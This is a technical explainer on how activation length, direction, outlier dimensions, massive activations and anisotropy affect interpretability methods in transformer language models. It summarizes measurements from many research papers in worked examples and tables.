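# Vector length, direction and anisotropy in neural network interpretability

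## What do an activation's length and direction tell us?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of it concerns vectors, the ordered lists of numbers that a network computes between input and output. A researcher may compare two vectors, project one onto another, split one into parts, or change one and observe how the output changes. The result depends on the vectors' lengths, their directions, and how a whole collection of them is distributed in space. If a method ignores one of these factors, it can produce a finding that disappears once someone controls for that factor.

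Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward one (the MLP), which works on each token separately. An activation is the vector the network computes for one token at one layer. In Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, an activation has 4,096 coordinates.

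Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. If h is a token's activation on entering a layer, a the attention output and m the MLP output, the next layer receives

h + a + m.

This running sum is the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the network rescales the sum and multiplies it by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) shows that once the scale is known, each logit is a sum of contributions, one from each component. Several interpretability methods use this decomposition.

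Many methods also rest on the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. If there is a direction for French text, an activation's component along it should measure how French the text is, and adding more of that direction should make the model more likely to write in French. The amount of a concept in an activation can be measured with or without taking the activation's length into account, and the two measurements can differ.

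### Measuring length, angle and spread

The norm of a vector x with d coordinates is its Euclidean length, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + …), summed over all d coordinates. Its direction is x̂ = x / ‖x‖, a vector of length 1. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and it mixes length with angle:

x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … = ‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos θ

Cosine similarity, (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Euclidean distance is the norm of the difference, ‖x − y‖, and its square is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x · y. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so distance and cosine rank pairs by similarity in the same order, though the rankings can differ when lengths are unequal.

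Suppose a researcher has a direction of length 1 for some concept and wants to find the tokens that express it most. One token's activation has norm 100 and cosine 0.2 with the direction, and another's has norm 10 and cosine 0.9. The dot product ranks the first token higher, 20 to 9, even though its activation points 78 degrees away from the direction and the second's only 26. Cosine ranks the second token higher. Which score reflects what the network uses depends on whether later layers receive the activations' lengths.

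A single large coordinate can also make cosine similarity misleading. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a dot product of 10,000 and each has norm √10,001, so their cosine is 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. The Euclidean distance is √2 in both cases because the shared 100 cancels in the subtraction. Language models have such coordinates, which researchers call outlier dimensions. They also have massive activations, which are extreme values confined to a few coordinates of a few tokens.

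The usual corrections form a ladder. Centring subtracts μ, the mean activation over a sample of tokens, to give x − μ. If every token in the sample has a first coordinate near 100, centring removes the problem. If that coordinate swings between 100 and −100 its mean is zero, and centring leaves it as dominant as before. Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the sample, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ, which deals with the swinging coordinate but not with coordinates that rise and fall together. Whitening removes those correlations as well. With C the covariance matrix of the sample, it computes

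C^(−1/2) (x − μ),

after which the activations vary equally in every direction. There is a price: whitening inflates directions in which the activations hardly varied, and some of that slight variation may be noise.

Anisotropy is the uneven spread of activations over directions. Researchers often measure it as the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens. The first reports that language model activations lie in a narrow cone were based on averages of this kind. As the example above shows, the average can be high even when the rest of the coordinates have nothing in common.

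### What a layer receives

In most current language models a layer does not work on the residual stream directly. Each attention or MLP block first normalizes its own copy of the stream, an arrangement called pre-normalization, and *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) stresses the corollary that the stream itself is never normalized. Models use one of two formulas:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / s + β

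RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r, with r = √((x₁² + x₂² + …) / d)

Here m is the mean of the vector's d coordinates and s is their standard deviation. The learned vectors γ (the gain) and β (the shift) are the same for every token, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. In practice, both formulas include a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of one activation's coordinates from each of them, whereas centring subtracts a separate mean for each coordinate, taken over many tokens, so LayerNorm alone does not centre a model's activations.

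RMSNorm keeps an activation's direction and sets its length to √d. The divisor r equals ‖x‖ / √d, so x / r equals √d times x̂. Multiplying x by ten also multiplies r by ten, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13) before the gain is applied. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that LayerNorm deletes the component of x along the vector (1, 1, …, 1) and sets the length of what remains to √d. The deletion rarely matters. When they ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, the activations in six were already almost perpendicular to that vector. The exception was GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, with an average angle of 101 degrees.

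Their measurements also show that normalization makes lengths much more even. In Llama-3-8B, the normalization before attention raised the average norm from 12 to 29 and reduced the maximum from 549 to 46. In GPT-2 XL, it reduced the average from 237 to 21 and the maximum from 7,186 to 37. For the two tokens competing over a concept, cosine similarity is therefore the score closer to what the next layer receives. Ignoring the gain, the long token's component along the concept direction is 0.2√d after normalization, and the short token's is 0.9√d.

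We say that a layer reads *mostly* direction because the gain stretches some coordinates more than others, which turns the vector. Gupta and colleagues found average angles between the stream and the attention input of 11 degrees in Pythia-6.9B, 20 in Llama-3-8B and 49 in GPT-Neo 1.3B. In Llama, the gain accounts for all of the rotation, because RMSNorm otherwise only divides the vector by a single number, which leaves its direction unchanged. A cosine similarity computed on the raw stream therefore only approximates the similarity of the vectors that a layer works with, and in some models the approximation is rough.

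A network may not need the rescaling much. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out that LayerNorm's mean subtraction, gain and shift can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves only the division by length. They removed that division from every GPT-2 model by replacing each token's own scale with a fixed average, one normalization layer at a time, and retraining the network briefly, for 300 to 800 steps in all. In GPT-2 XL the prediction loss rose by only about 0.03. However, the tokens' activations had more similar lengths in the retrained networks, partly because the training procedure penalized differences, so the result doesn't show that uneven lengths are harmless.

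### Where length still counts

The longer an activation is, the less a vector of a given length can turn it when added. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns it by 45 degrees, but the same addition turns an activation of length 100 by less than 6 degrees. In general, adding a perpendicular vector of length s to an activation x turns it by arctan(s / ‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the activation's length. This applies both to the vectors that later layers add and to steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's output.

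Deeper layers therefore have to write longer vectors to have the same influence. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest calculation. If L layers each write an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared norm of the sum is L, so its norm is about √L. The next layer needs an output of roughly that length to overwrite the sum, which means a length of 8 after 64 layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) measures updates by the angle between successive activations, on the grounds that normalization makes the angle the part that matters, and also finds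 small steps through most of the middle layers.

Gradients depend on length as well. A gradient estimates how much the output would change for a small change in an activation, and both training and several attribution methods use it. Differentiating RMSNorm, again without the gain, gives

(√d / ‖x‖) (I − x̂x̂ᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. The first factor means that the same small change has half the effect on an activation twice as long. The second removes any change along the activation's own direction, so a gradient gives such a change no credit at all. During training the growth of the stream shows up as an imbalance: *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports gradients in pre-normalized networks that are disproportionately large in shallow layers and fade in deeper ones.

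A network can also use length itself. A few neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 have large output weights but move all logits by about the same amount, which on its own leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. However, they can also lengthen the final activation. The last normalization then divides by a larger number, which moves the logits closer together and makes the prediction less certain. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium by fixing three such "confidence neurons" at their average values. Predictions got worse in the original model but did not change in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, though they suspect that losing the effect of these neurons explains only part of it.

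Some tools take their input from the raw stream, so they include lengths that the layers never receive. How much this matters has to be measured case by case. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares the same probe for grammatical structure on raw and normalized activations. At their best depths, the two versions scored 0.7755 and 0.7741. The scores differed by more than 0.015 only in the deepest part of the network, where the raw norms rise steeply.

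### How norms grow with depth

That rise is a general tendency. Measurements from 2023 show an increase of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL from layer 5 to layer 41, which compounds to nearly fivefold. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the growth as exponential in several models and notes a possible cause. The weight matrices that write into the stream grow at a similar rate, while those that read from it keep a constant norm.

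Independent contributions of equal size would produce only the √L growth calculated above. Exponential growth requires each layer to add a longer vector than the previous layer did. Even when given random vectors of standard length, the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 of GPT-2 XL produce outputs that grow by about the same 4.5% from each layer to the next. A good part of the growth therefore comes from the learned weights.

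The explanation proposed in 2023 for why norms grow across layers is that old content is hard to erase. To erase a vector v from the stream, a layer would have to write exactly −v, but it receives the stream only after normalization has removed the original length of v. It is easier to write new content slightly larger than the old, so that the old content becomes a smaller share of the stream. This remains a conjecture, with some support from an exception at the first token position, where norms rise sharply and later fall. The first token cannot attend to any other token, so its activation is nearly the same in every text, and a layer could learn the correct length to subtract. However, norms also fall in the later layers of some Pythia and GPT-Neo models, which fits the explanation less well.

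The learned gains may partly explain the large outputs. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests they are the likely source, since training usually keeps the other weights small. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined the gains of 16 models from nine families and found that those attached to the MLP blocks mostly grow with depth. Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B showed no clear pattern, and neither did the gains on attention blocks. Srivastava and Kanan interpret the growth as the network's way of encoding a layer's depth. A need for larger outputs in deeper layers could produce the same trend, and the measurement does not distinguish between the two explanations.

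The 4.5% figure applies to only one model. Across the layers analysed in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the norm grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The growth is not always steady, either. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) finds two stages in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with a sharp rise in about the last quarter of the layers.

Some recent models change the residual stream itself. In *Attention Residuals*, the Kimi Team (2026) argue that the plain running sum buries early layers' outputs under later ones, and they replace it with a weighted selection from earlier outputs, which keeps magnitudes bounded. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses this design. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), it groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, and each read draws on at most nine sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)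 describes replacing the single stream with several parallel streams whose mixing is constrained. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. For such models, "the norm of the residual stream" is ambiguous unless one specifies the stream.

Developers disagree about whether growth is a fault. Srivastava and Kanan let the stream grow even larger and regulated what each block reads from it and writes to it. Their networks needed an estimated 3.4 times less training compute to match the loss of an ordinary pre-normalized model with 1.3 billion parameters. Uneven norms are therefore likely to remain a practical concern for anyone who works with raw activations.

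### What common tools take for granted

Each entry below describes either when a tool's plain version can be trusted or how the tool deals with the problem.

| Tool | Norm | Origin | Spread over directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Length carries no relevant information | Zero is a meaningful reference point; a shared offset distorts the scores | No few coordinates dominate |
| Euclidean distance | Differences in length are real differences | No assumption: a shared offset cancels | Coordinates have comparable scales |
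| Dot product with a concept direction | A longer activation has more of the concept | A score of zero means the concept is absent | Outlier dimensions contribute little to the score |
| Linear probe (a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations) | Length does not give away the property | A bias term absorbs a fixed offset | Coordinates have comparable scales, if training penalizes large weights |
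| Centered kernel alignment (a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs) | Overall scale cancels, but a few very long activations can dominate | Subtracts the mean first | Directions with high variance deserve the most weight |
| Direct logit attribution (an estimate of what one component adds to an output token's score) | The normalization scale would stay the same without the component | An output of zero is the right baseline for the component | No assumption |
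| Sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions) | Errors on long activations deserve more weight, unless the researcher rescales first | A learned bias can absorb the mean | Directions with high variance deserve the most weight |
| Steering vector | One added length suits every token and layer | A shared offset cancels if the vector is a difference of two averages | Equal lengths disturb the model equally in all directions |

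## Where do extreme coordinates and oversized tokens come from?

Outlier dimensions and massive activations both put very large numbers into a model's activations, and researchers often confuse them. An outlier dimension is extreme on most tokens, while a massive activation occurs on only a few, usually including the first token of the text. They need different corrections because centring works for a coordinate that stays near one large value but hardly changes a token whose norm is a hundred times larger than the rest.

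### Two phenomena with separate histories

Outlier dimensions became widely known through an engineering problem. To save memory, engineers often store a model's numbers in 8 bits, which allows about 255 evenly spaced levels between the largest negative and the largest positive value. If one coordinate reaches 60, neighbouring levels are almost 0.5 apart and a value of 0.2 rounds to zero. *LLM.int8()* (2022), by Tim Dettmers and colleagues, traced the failure of large 8-bit models to such coordinates. It counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude was 6 or more in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of token positions. Models with up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven. Setting these to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%.

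The spread of outliers across layers was gradual when plotted against perplexity, but looked abrupt when plotted against model size. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100%. There may therefore be no particular size at which outliers suddenly become widespread.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations and loosely defined them as values above 100 that are also roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values in a layer qualified, and they occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token had them, while in Mixtral-8x7B, words such as "and" and "of" could have them too.

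When Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the 2022 definition to the two LLaMA2 models, they found 10 outlier dimensions in one and 25 in the other. None were coordinates of massive activations. The two are less distinct in GPT-2. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that in GPT-2 Medium the same coordinates are extreme at every position and most extreme at the first. Specialists still mix the two up. For example, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) cites the outlier dimensions described in 2022 as the first observation of massive activations.

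Massive activations hardly vary from text to text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. To test what these activations do, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote them at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-13B, setting them to zero raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729 and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 72% to 38%. Setting them to their average over many texts barely changed either measure. The model therefore depends on these values but does not use them to store information about the particular text.

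### How a huge value becomes an attention sink

The first token's activation starts at an ordinary size. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the MLP of the second layer writes massive values into some of its coordinates. The following layers add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to those coordinates, so the massive values stay in the residual stream. The MLP of layer 31, the second-to-last layer, then cancels them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. This supports the conjecture from the previous section that a layer can erase content from the first token because it can learn how much to subtract.

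While the massive values are present, normalization shrinks the token's other coordinates. For example, suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, two of them at 2,500 and −1,500 and the rest around 0.2. Its norm is about 2,915, so RMSNorm divides every coordinate by 2,915/64, or about 46. The two large values become 55 and −33, and the others drop to about 0.004. Without the two large values, the others would be about 1. The massive values also keep nearly the same ratio from token to token, so after normalization all tokens that have them enter the next attention block as almost the same vector. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarities between these tokens approach 1, although the tokens differed before the MLP added the massive values.

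An attention head takes the dot product of a query vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector from each token it can attend to. The softmax function turns these dot products into weights that add up to 1. A token whose activation is nearly constant has a nearly constant key, so a head can learn queries that score highly against that key whatever the text is about. The token then becomes an attention sink, which receives much of the attention but, as a later section shows, passes on little information.

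A default target is useful because the weights have to add up to 1. A head that matches brackets, for instance, must attend to something even when the text contains no brackets. Kaul and colleagues tested this explanation by changing softmax to

exp(xᵢ) / (1 + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …),

which allows all the weights to be close to zero. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, the first token had received the largest weight in 53% of cases, counting each head and query separately. With the new function the share was 2%, and the model predicted text equally well. The first token is the usual sink because it is the only one that every other token can see. When Kaul and colleagues trained a model whose first ten tokens could all see one another, the fifth token became the sink.

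Sinks do not require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread sinks are.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
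| A bounded function of each coordinate in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention channel, controlled by the current activation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalization reduced the largest value by 86% but left sinks about as common as before. Training only on late positions increased the largest value tenfold and made sinks rare. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby tokens, which matters less if the training loss excludes predictions from short contexts. A gate lets a head reduce its own output directly instead of using a sink.

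### What sets off a massive activation?

Three papers from 2026 agree that an early MLP writes the massive values but disagree about why it does so for particular tokens. In Llama-style models an MLP computes

W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h).

Here h is the normalized activation and the three Ws are weight matrices. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The formula multiplies two terms that both grow with h, so the output can grow quadratically. For example, tripling the component of h along a suitable direction can make the output nine times larger.

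Sun, Canziani and colleagues simplify the formula by assuming that SiLU leaves its inputs unchanged. Each affected coordinate of the output is then approximately

λ (s · h)²,

where s is a direction of length 1 and λ is a large constant. In Llama 2 7B, the affected coordinates have different values of λ but nearly the same s, which explains why they become massive together and in fixed proportions. The first token aligns with s because it can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks take a similar route, since many early heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

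Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, give the normalization before the MLP a larger role. In Qwen3-4B, their main case, the first token's activation at layer 7 is concentrated in coordinates where the normalization has large gains. The normalization therefore stretches it more than other tokens, and the MLP amplifies the result. When they removed the normalization, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. When they removed the MLP instead, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in later ones. They trace massive activations to a single layer in each of ten models, but the result of removing the MLP fits poorly with a single origin, since other layers could evidently produce large values too.

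In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the trigger for massive activations to one coordinate of h, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, this coordinate was 8.8 for the first token, and the token's other coordinates were all below 2 in magnitude. They then fed the MLP random vectors. Swapping a vector's largest entry into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but swapping it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They also prove that as the value x of any one coordinate grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. For coordinate 894, almost all of that vector comes from a single column of W_down, which has a few extreme entries. They found a coordinate with this role in each of six models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

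One of their results suggests that coordinate 894 is not the only cause of the attention sink. They overwrote the coordinate for the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, which includes the range they report for ordinary tokens (about −0.8 to 1.0). It dropped to 0.46 only when they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower. So although a high value in coordinate 894 can cause massive activations, the sink does not depend on the value being high.

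The three accounts overlap. If s points almost exactly along one coordinate, (s · h)² is the square of that coordinate, and the formulas from Sun, Canziani and colleagues and from Mao and colleagues have the same form. A large gain on the coordinate could explain why it stands out after normalization. The accounts differ most on SiLU. Mao and colleagues compared its inputs and outputs for the first token and found a cosine similarity of 0.97 in LLaMA-2-7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The simplified formula therefore fits the model for which Sun, Canziani and colleagues derived it reasonably well, but it fits some others poorly.

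When two of the papers cover the same model, they mostly agree on the layer where the jump occurs. For Qwen3-8B, both Sun, Canziani and colleagues and Shi and colleagues name layer 7. For Qwen2.5-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 both contribute, while Shi and colleagues name only layer 4. The gap is larger for Llama 3.1 8B, where Shi and colleagues place the jump at layer 6, while Mao and colleagues find it in the second layer of a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned. Fine-tuning is unlikely to move the jump that far, so the difference probably comes from the two teams' criteria.

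Mao and colleagues leave open why training produces the trigger. The results also may not extend to other kinds of input. In *Mind the Spike* (2026), only ten of 25 models that process both images and text produced massive activations on image tokens.

### Why should any single coordinate stand out?

Outlier dimensions contradict the expectation that the coordinates of the residual stream should, in theory, be interchangeable. Layers read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix to match would change the coordinates but not the network's outputs. A strong direction should therefore be spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its length in each. When individual coordinates are special, as outlier dimensions are, researchers say that the network has a privileged basis.

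Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme. For an activation whose coordinates have mean m, it is

average of (xᵢ − m)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − m)²)².

The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector resemble draws from a normal distribution, so their kurtosis is about 3. If one coordinate dominates, the kurtosis approaches the number of dimensions, d, which was 1,280 in a 200-million-parameter model studied at Anthropic. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3. After a random rotation, the same activations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so the extreme values had been aligned with individual coordinates. However, rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the activations remain just as lopsided, and a dominant direction distorts cosine similarity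 as much as before.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of these outliers. One possible cause was LayerNorm, because it has a separate gain for each coordinate, but a model with RMSNorm and one shared gain had outliers at least as extreme. Another was rounding error in computer arithmetic, which might favour particular coordinates. If it did, rotating the weights of a trained model would have hurt its predictions, but the loss barely changed when they tried this.

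They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one, all layers shared a single rotation. The stream's kurtosis was about 3, but extreme values appeared in the rotated coordinates where the layers computed. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation, and only slight traces of outliers remained. Both models predicted text as well as an ordinary one. Outliers thus seem to need many layers working in the same coordinates, and a model can predict text well without outliers.

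The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimizer most developers use to train networks. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this moves every weight by about the same amount. If the gradient is (10, 0.1), plain gradient descent moves along (10, 0.1), while Adam moves along (1, 1), about 44 degrees away. If one axis pointed along the gradient, Adam would move exactly along the gradient too. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this dependence on the axes creates the privileged basis, but they did not test this.

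Later work confirms that Adam's results depend on the choice of axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that, in a simple model that learns a matrix as the product of two others, a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but left gradient descent's solution unchanged up to rounding error. In transformers, Adam appears to benefit from the usual axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trained a 124-million-parameter model less well when all the parameters were randomly rotated together.

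The forum post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* argues that Adam causes the outliers. Diego Caples, who co-wrote it, explains that gradient descent treats all directions alike, so it is very unlikely to settle on the axes by chance. Kaul and colleagues compared optimizers on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Average kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.2 with plain gradient descent, but the model trained with gradient descent made much worse predictions, even after training for eight times as long. The team then built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient, applies Adam's rule and rotates the result back. OrthoAdam brought kurtosis down to 3.0, and the model trained with it predicted about as well as the one trained with Adam.

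Kaul and colleagues got that result using their modified softmax and a single gain for all coordinates. When they gave each coordinate its own gain again, kurtosis rose to 381 even though they still used OrthoAdam, so Adam is not the only possible cause.

Kaul and colleagues also tested the softmax and optimizer changes separately, which gives evidence on whether extreme values in the first token and in other tokens have different causes. In GPT-2, the new softmax alone reduced the first token's kurtosis from 515 to 175 and left that of the other tokens at about 140. OrthoAdam alone reduced the other tokens' kurtosis from 142 to 20, but the first token's only from 515 to 446. They conclude that heavy attention to the first token and outlier activations are unrelated and need separate remedies, though they consider it plausible that the first token's most extreme values are linked to attention.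 In a Llama-style model of the same size, however, OrthoAdam alone changed neither kurtosis value, and only both changes together brought them below 10, so the causes can evidently interact.

For massive activations, the architecture may matter more than the optimizer. The 7-billion-parameter models in the table above all used a variant of Adam, and changing normalization or attention was enough to keep the largest value below 600. The newer optimizer Muon provides another test, because *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* shows that its updates don't depend on the choice of coordinate axes. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small and mixed differences in kurtosis between Muon and Adam, but it compared them in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another, so its results are weak evidence about training from scratch. The optimizer may also affect the spread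 of directions, the subject of the next section. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) argues that Adam's average of squared gradients helps make token embeddings anisotropic.

### A constant push towards common words

Some outlier dimensions have a known function. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model predicted the next word after each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates.

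Pythia-12B had 36 extreme coordinates. When Macocco and colleagues set them to zero, the model's accuracy fell from 43% to 34%, and it predicted a wider variety of tokens. Zeroing 36 random coordinates had almost no effect on accuracy. When they kept only the 36 extreme coordinates and set all the others to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

A token's logit is the dot product of the final activation with that token's row of the output matrix, so it is exactly the sum of a contribution from the outlier dimensions and one from the rest. When Pythia-12B predicts one of the common words whose logits the outlier dimensions raise, these 36 dimensions contribute about as much to the word's logit as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. They make a similar contribution even where a common word would be wrong. In passages where the model predicts "States", for example,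 they still add about 5 to the logit of "the". The model predicts "States" anyway because the other coordinates raise its logit by more.

Saved copies of Pythia-12B from different stages of training show that the model favoured common words before it came to rely on outlier dimensions to do so. After 500 training steps it already over-predicted common words but had only one outlier dimension. By step 4,000 it had 38, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. At step 16,000, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

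The pattern held in five of the eight models, from the Pythia, Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered performance by less than half a percentage point. StableLM-12B lost 19 points, but its outlier dimensions did not favour common words, so they must do something else. The finding also does not explain the outlier dimensions of earlier layers, because most of those in the last layer become extreme only in the final few layers. Macocco and colleagues mention a 2022 study of BERT, an older kind of language model, in which removing outlier dimensions seemed to make common words more likely. They suggest that differences in the models and in the definition of an outlier may explain the conflict.

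### Mechanism or by-product?

A trained model relies on these values. When Shi and colleagues masked the largest coordinates of the first token in Qwen3-4B, from the point where its massive activation appears, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 87% to 29%. But models can be trained without them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a model with an extra learned key and value in its attention heads to serve as an explicit constant, and it formed no massive activations. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes from Kaul and colleagues reduced the first token's kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making predictions worse.

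The extreme values seem to be largely a by-product of the useful functions they serve. A model benefits from a default target for attention and a bias towards common words, but it can have either without values in the thousands. The size of these values depends on incidental training settings. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, the largest value tripled to 12,275 and perplexity got slightly worse. A very large coordinate therefore suggests that the model may depend on it, but its size is a poor measure of how much information it carries about the text.

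## Are language models' representations really squeezed into a narrow cone?

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) shaped how researchers pictured language models before outlier dimensions were well known. It studied GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older network without attention. In almost every layer, the activations for randomly chosen words pointed in similar directions, so they seemed to lie in a narrow cone. Their average cosine similarity would be 0 if activations were spread evenly over all directions, but in GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and rose to nearly 1 in layer 12, the last.

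Ethayarajh also measured how similar a word's activations are across contexts. For a word such as "dog", this self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between its activations in different sentences. Ethayarajh then subtracted the average cosine similarity between random words, since a score of 0.95 means little if random words already reach 0.99. The adjusted self-similarity fell towards the upper layers of all three models. In GPT-2's last layer it was close to zero, so a word's activations in different sentences seemed hardly more similar to each other than those of random words.

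Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers make representations more specific to their context, and that anisotropy is inherent in this process or at least a by-product of it. A single fixed vector for each word would be a poor substitute for these representations, because it could account for less than 5% of the variance in the word's activations. Ethayarajh also suggested that penalizing anisotropy during training might produce better models.

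### Which coordinates make up a cosine?

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, checked how much of the activation these similarities depend on. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) + u₂v₂ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) + …

They averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, then divided it by the average cosine to get that coordinate's share. Their transformers had 768 coordinates, so equal shares would be 0.13% each.

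A coordinate can contribute a large share of the average similarity without determining which pairs look similar. To test for this, researchers deleted the coordinates with the largest shares, recomputed the similarity of every pair, and correlated the new values with the old ones. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of variation in the original similarities that the remaining coordinates can account for. A value near 1 means that the deletion made little difference to which pairs look similar.

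The table gives their results for some late layers. RoBERTa and XLNet are transformers from 2019, and Word2Vec and GloVe are older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of the top coordinate | r² after deleting one | r² after deleting three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
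| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
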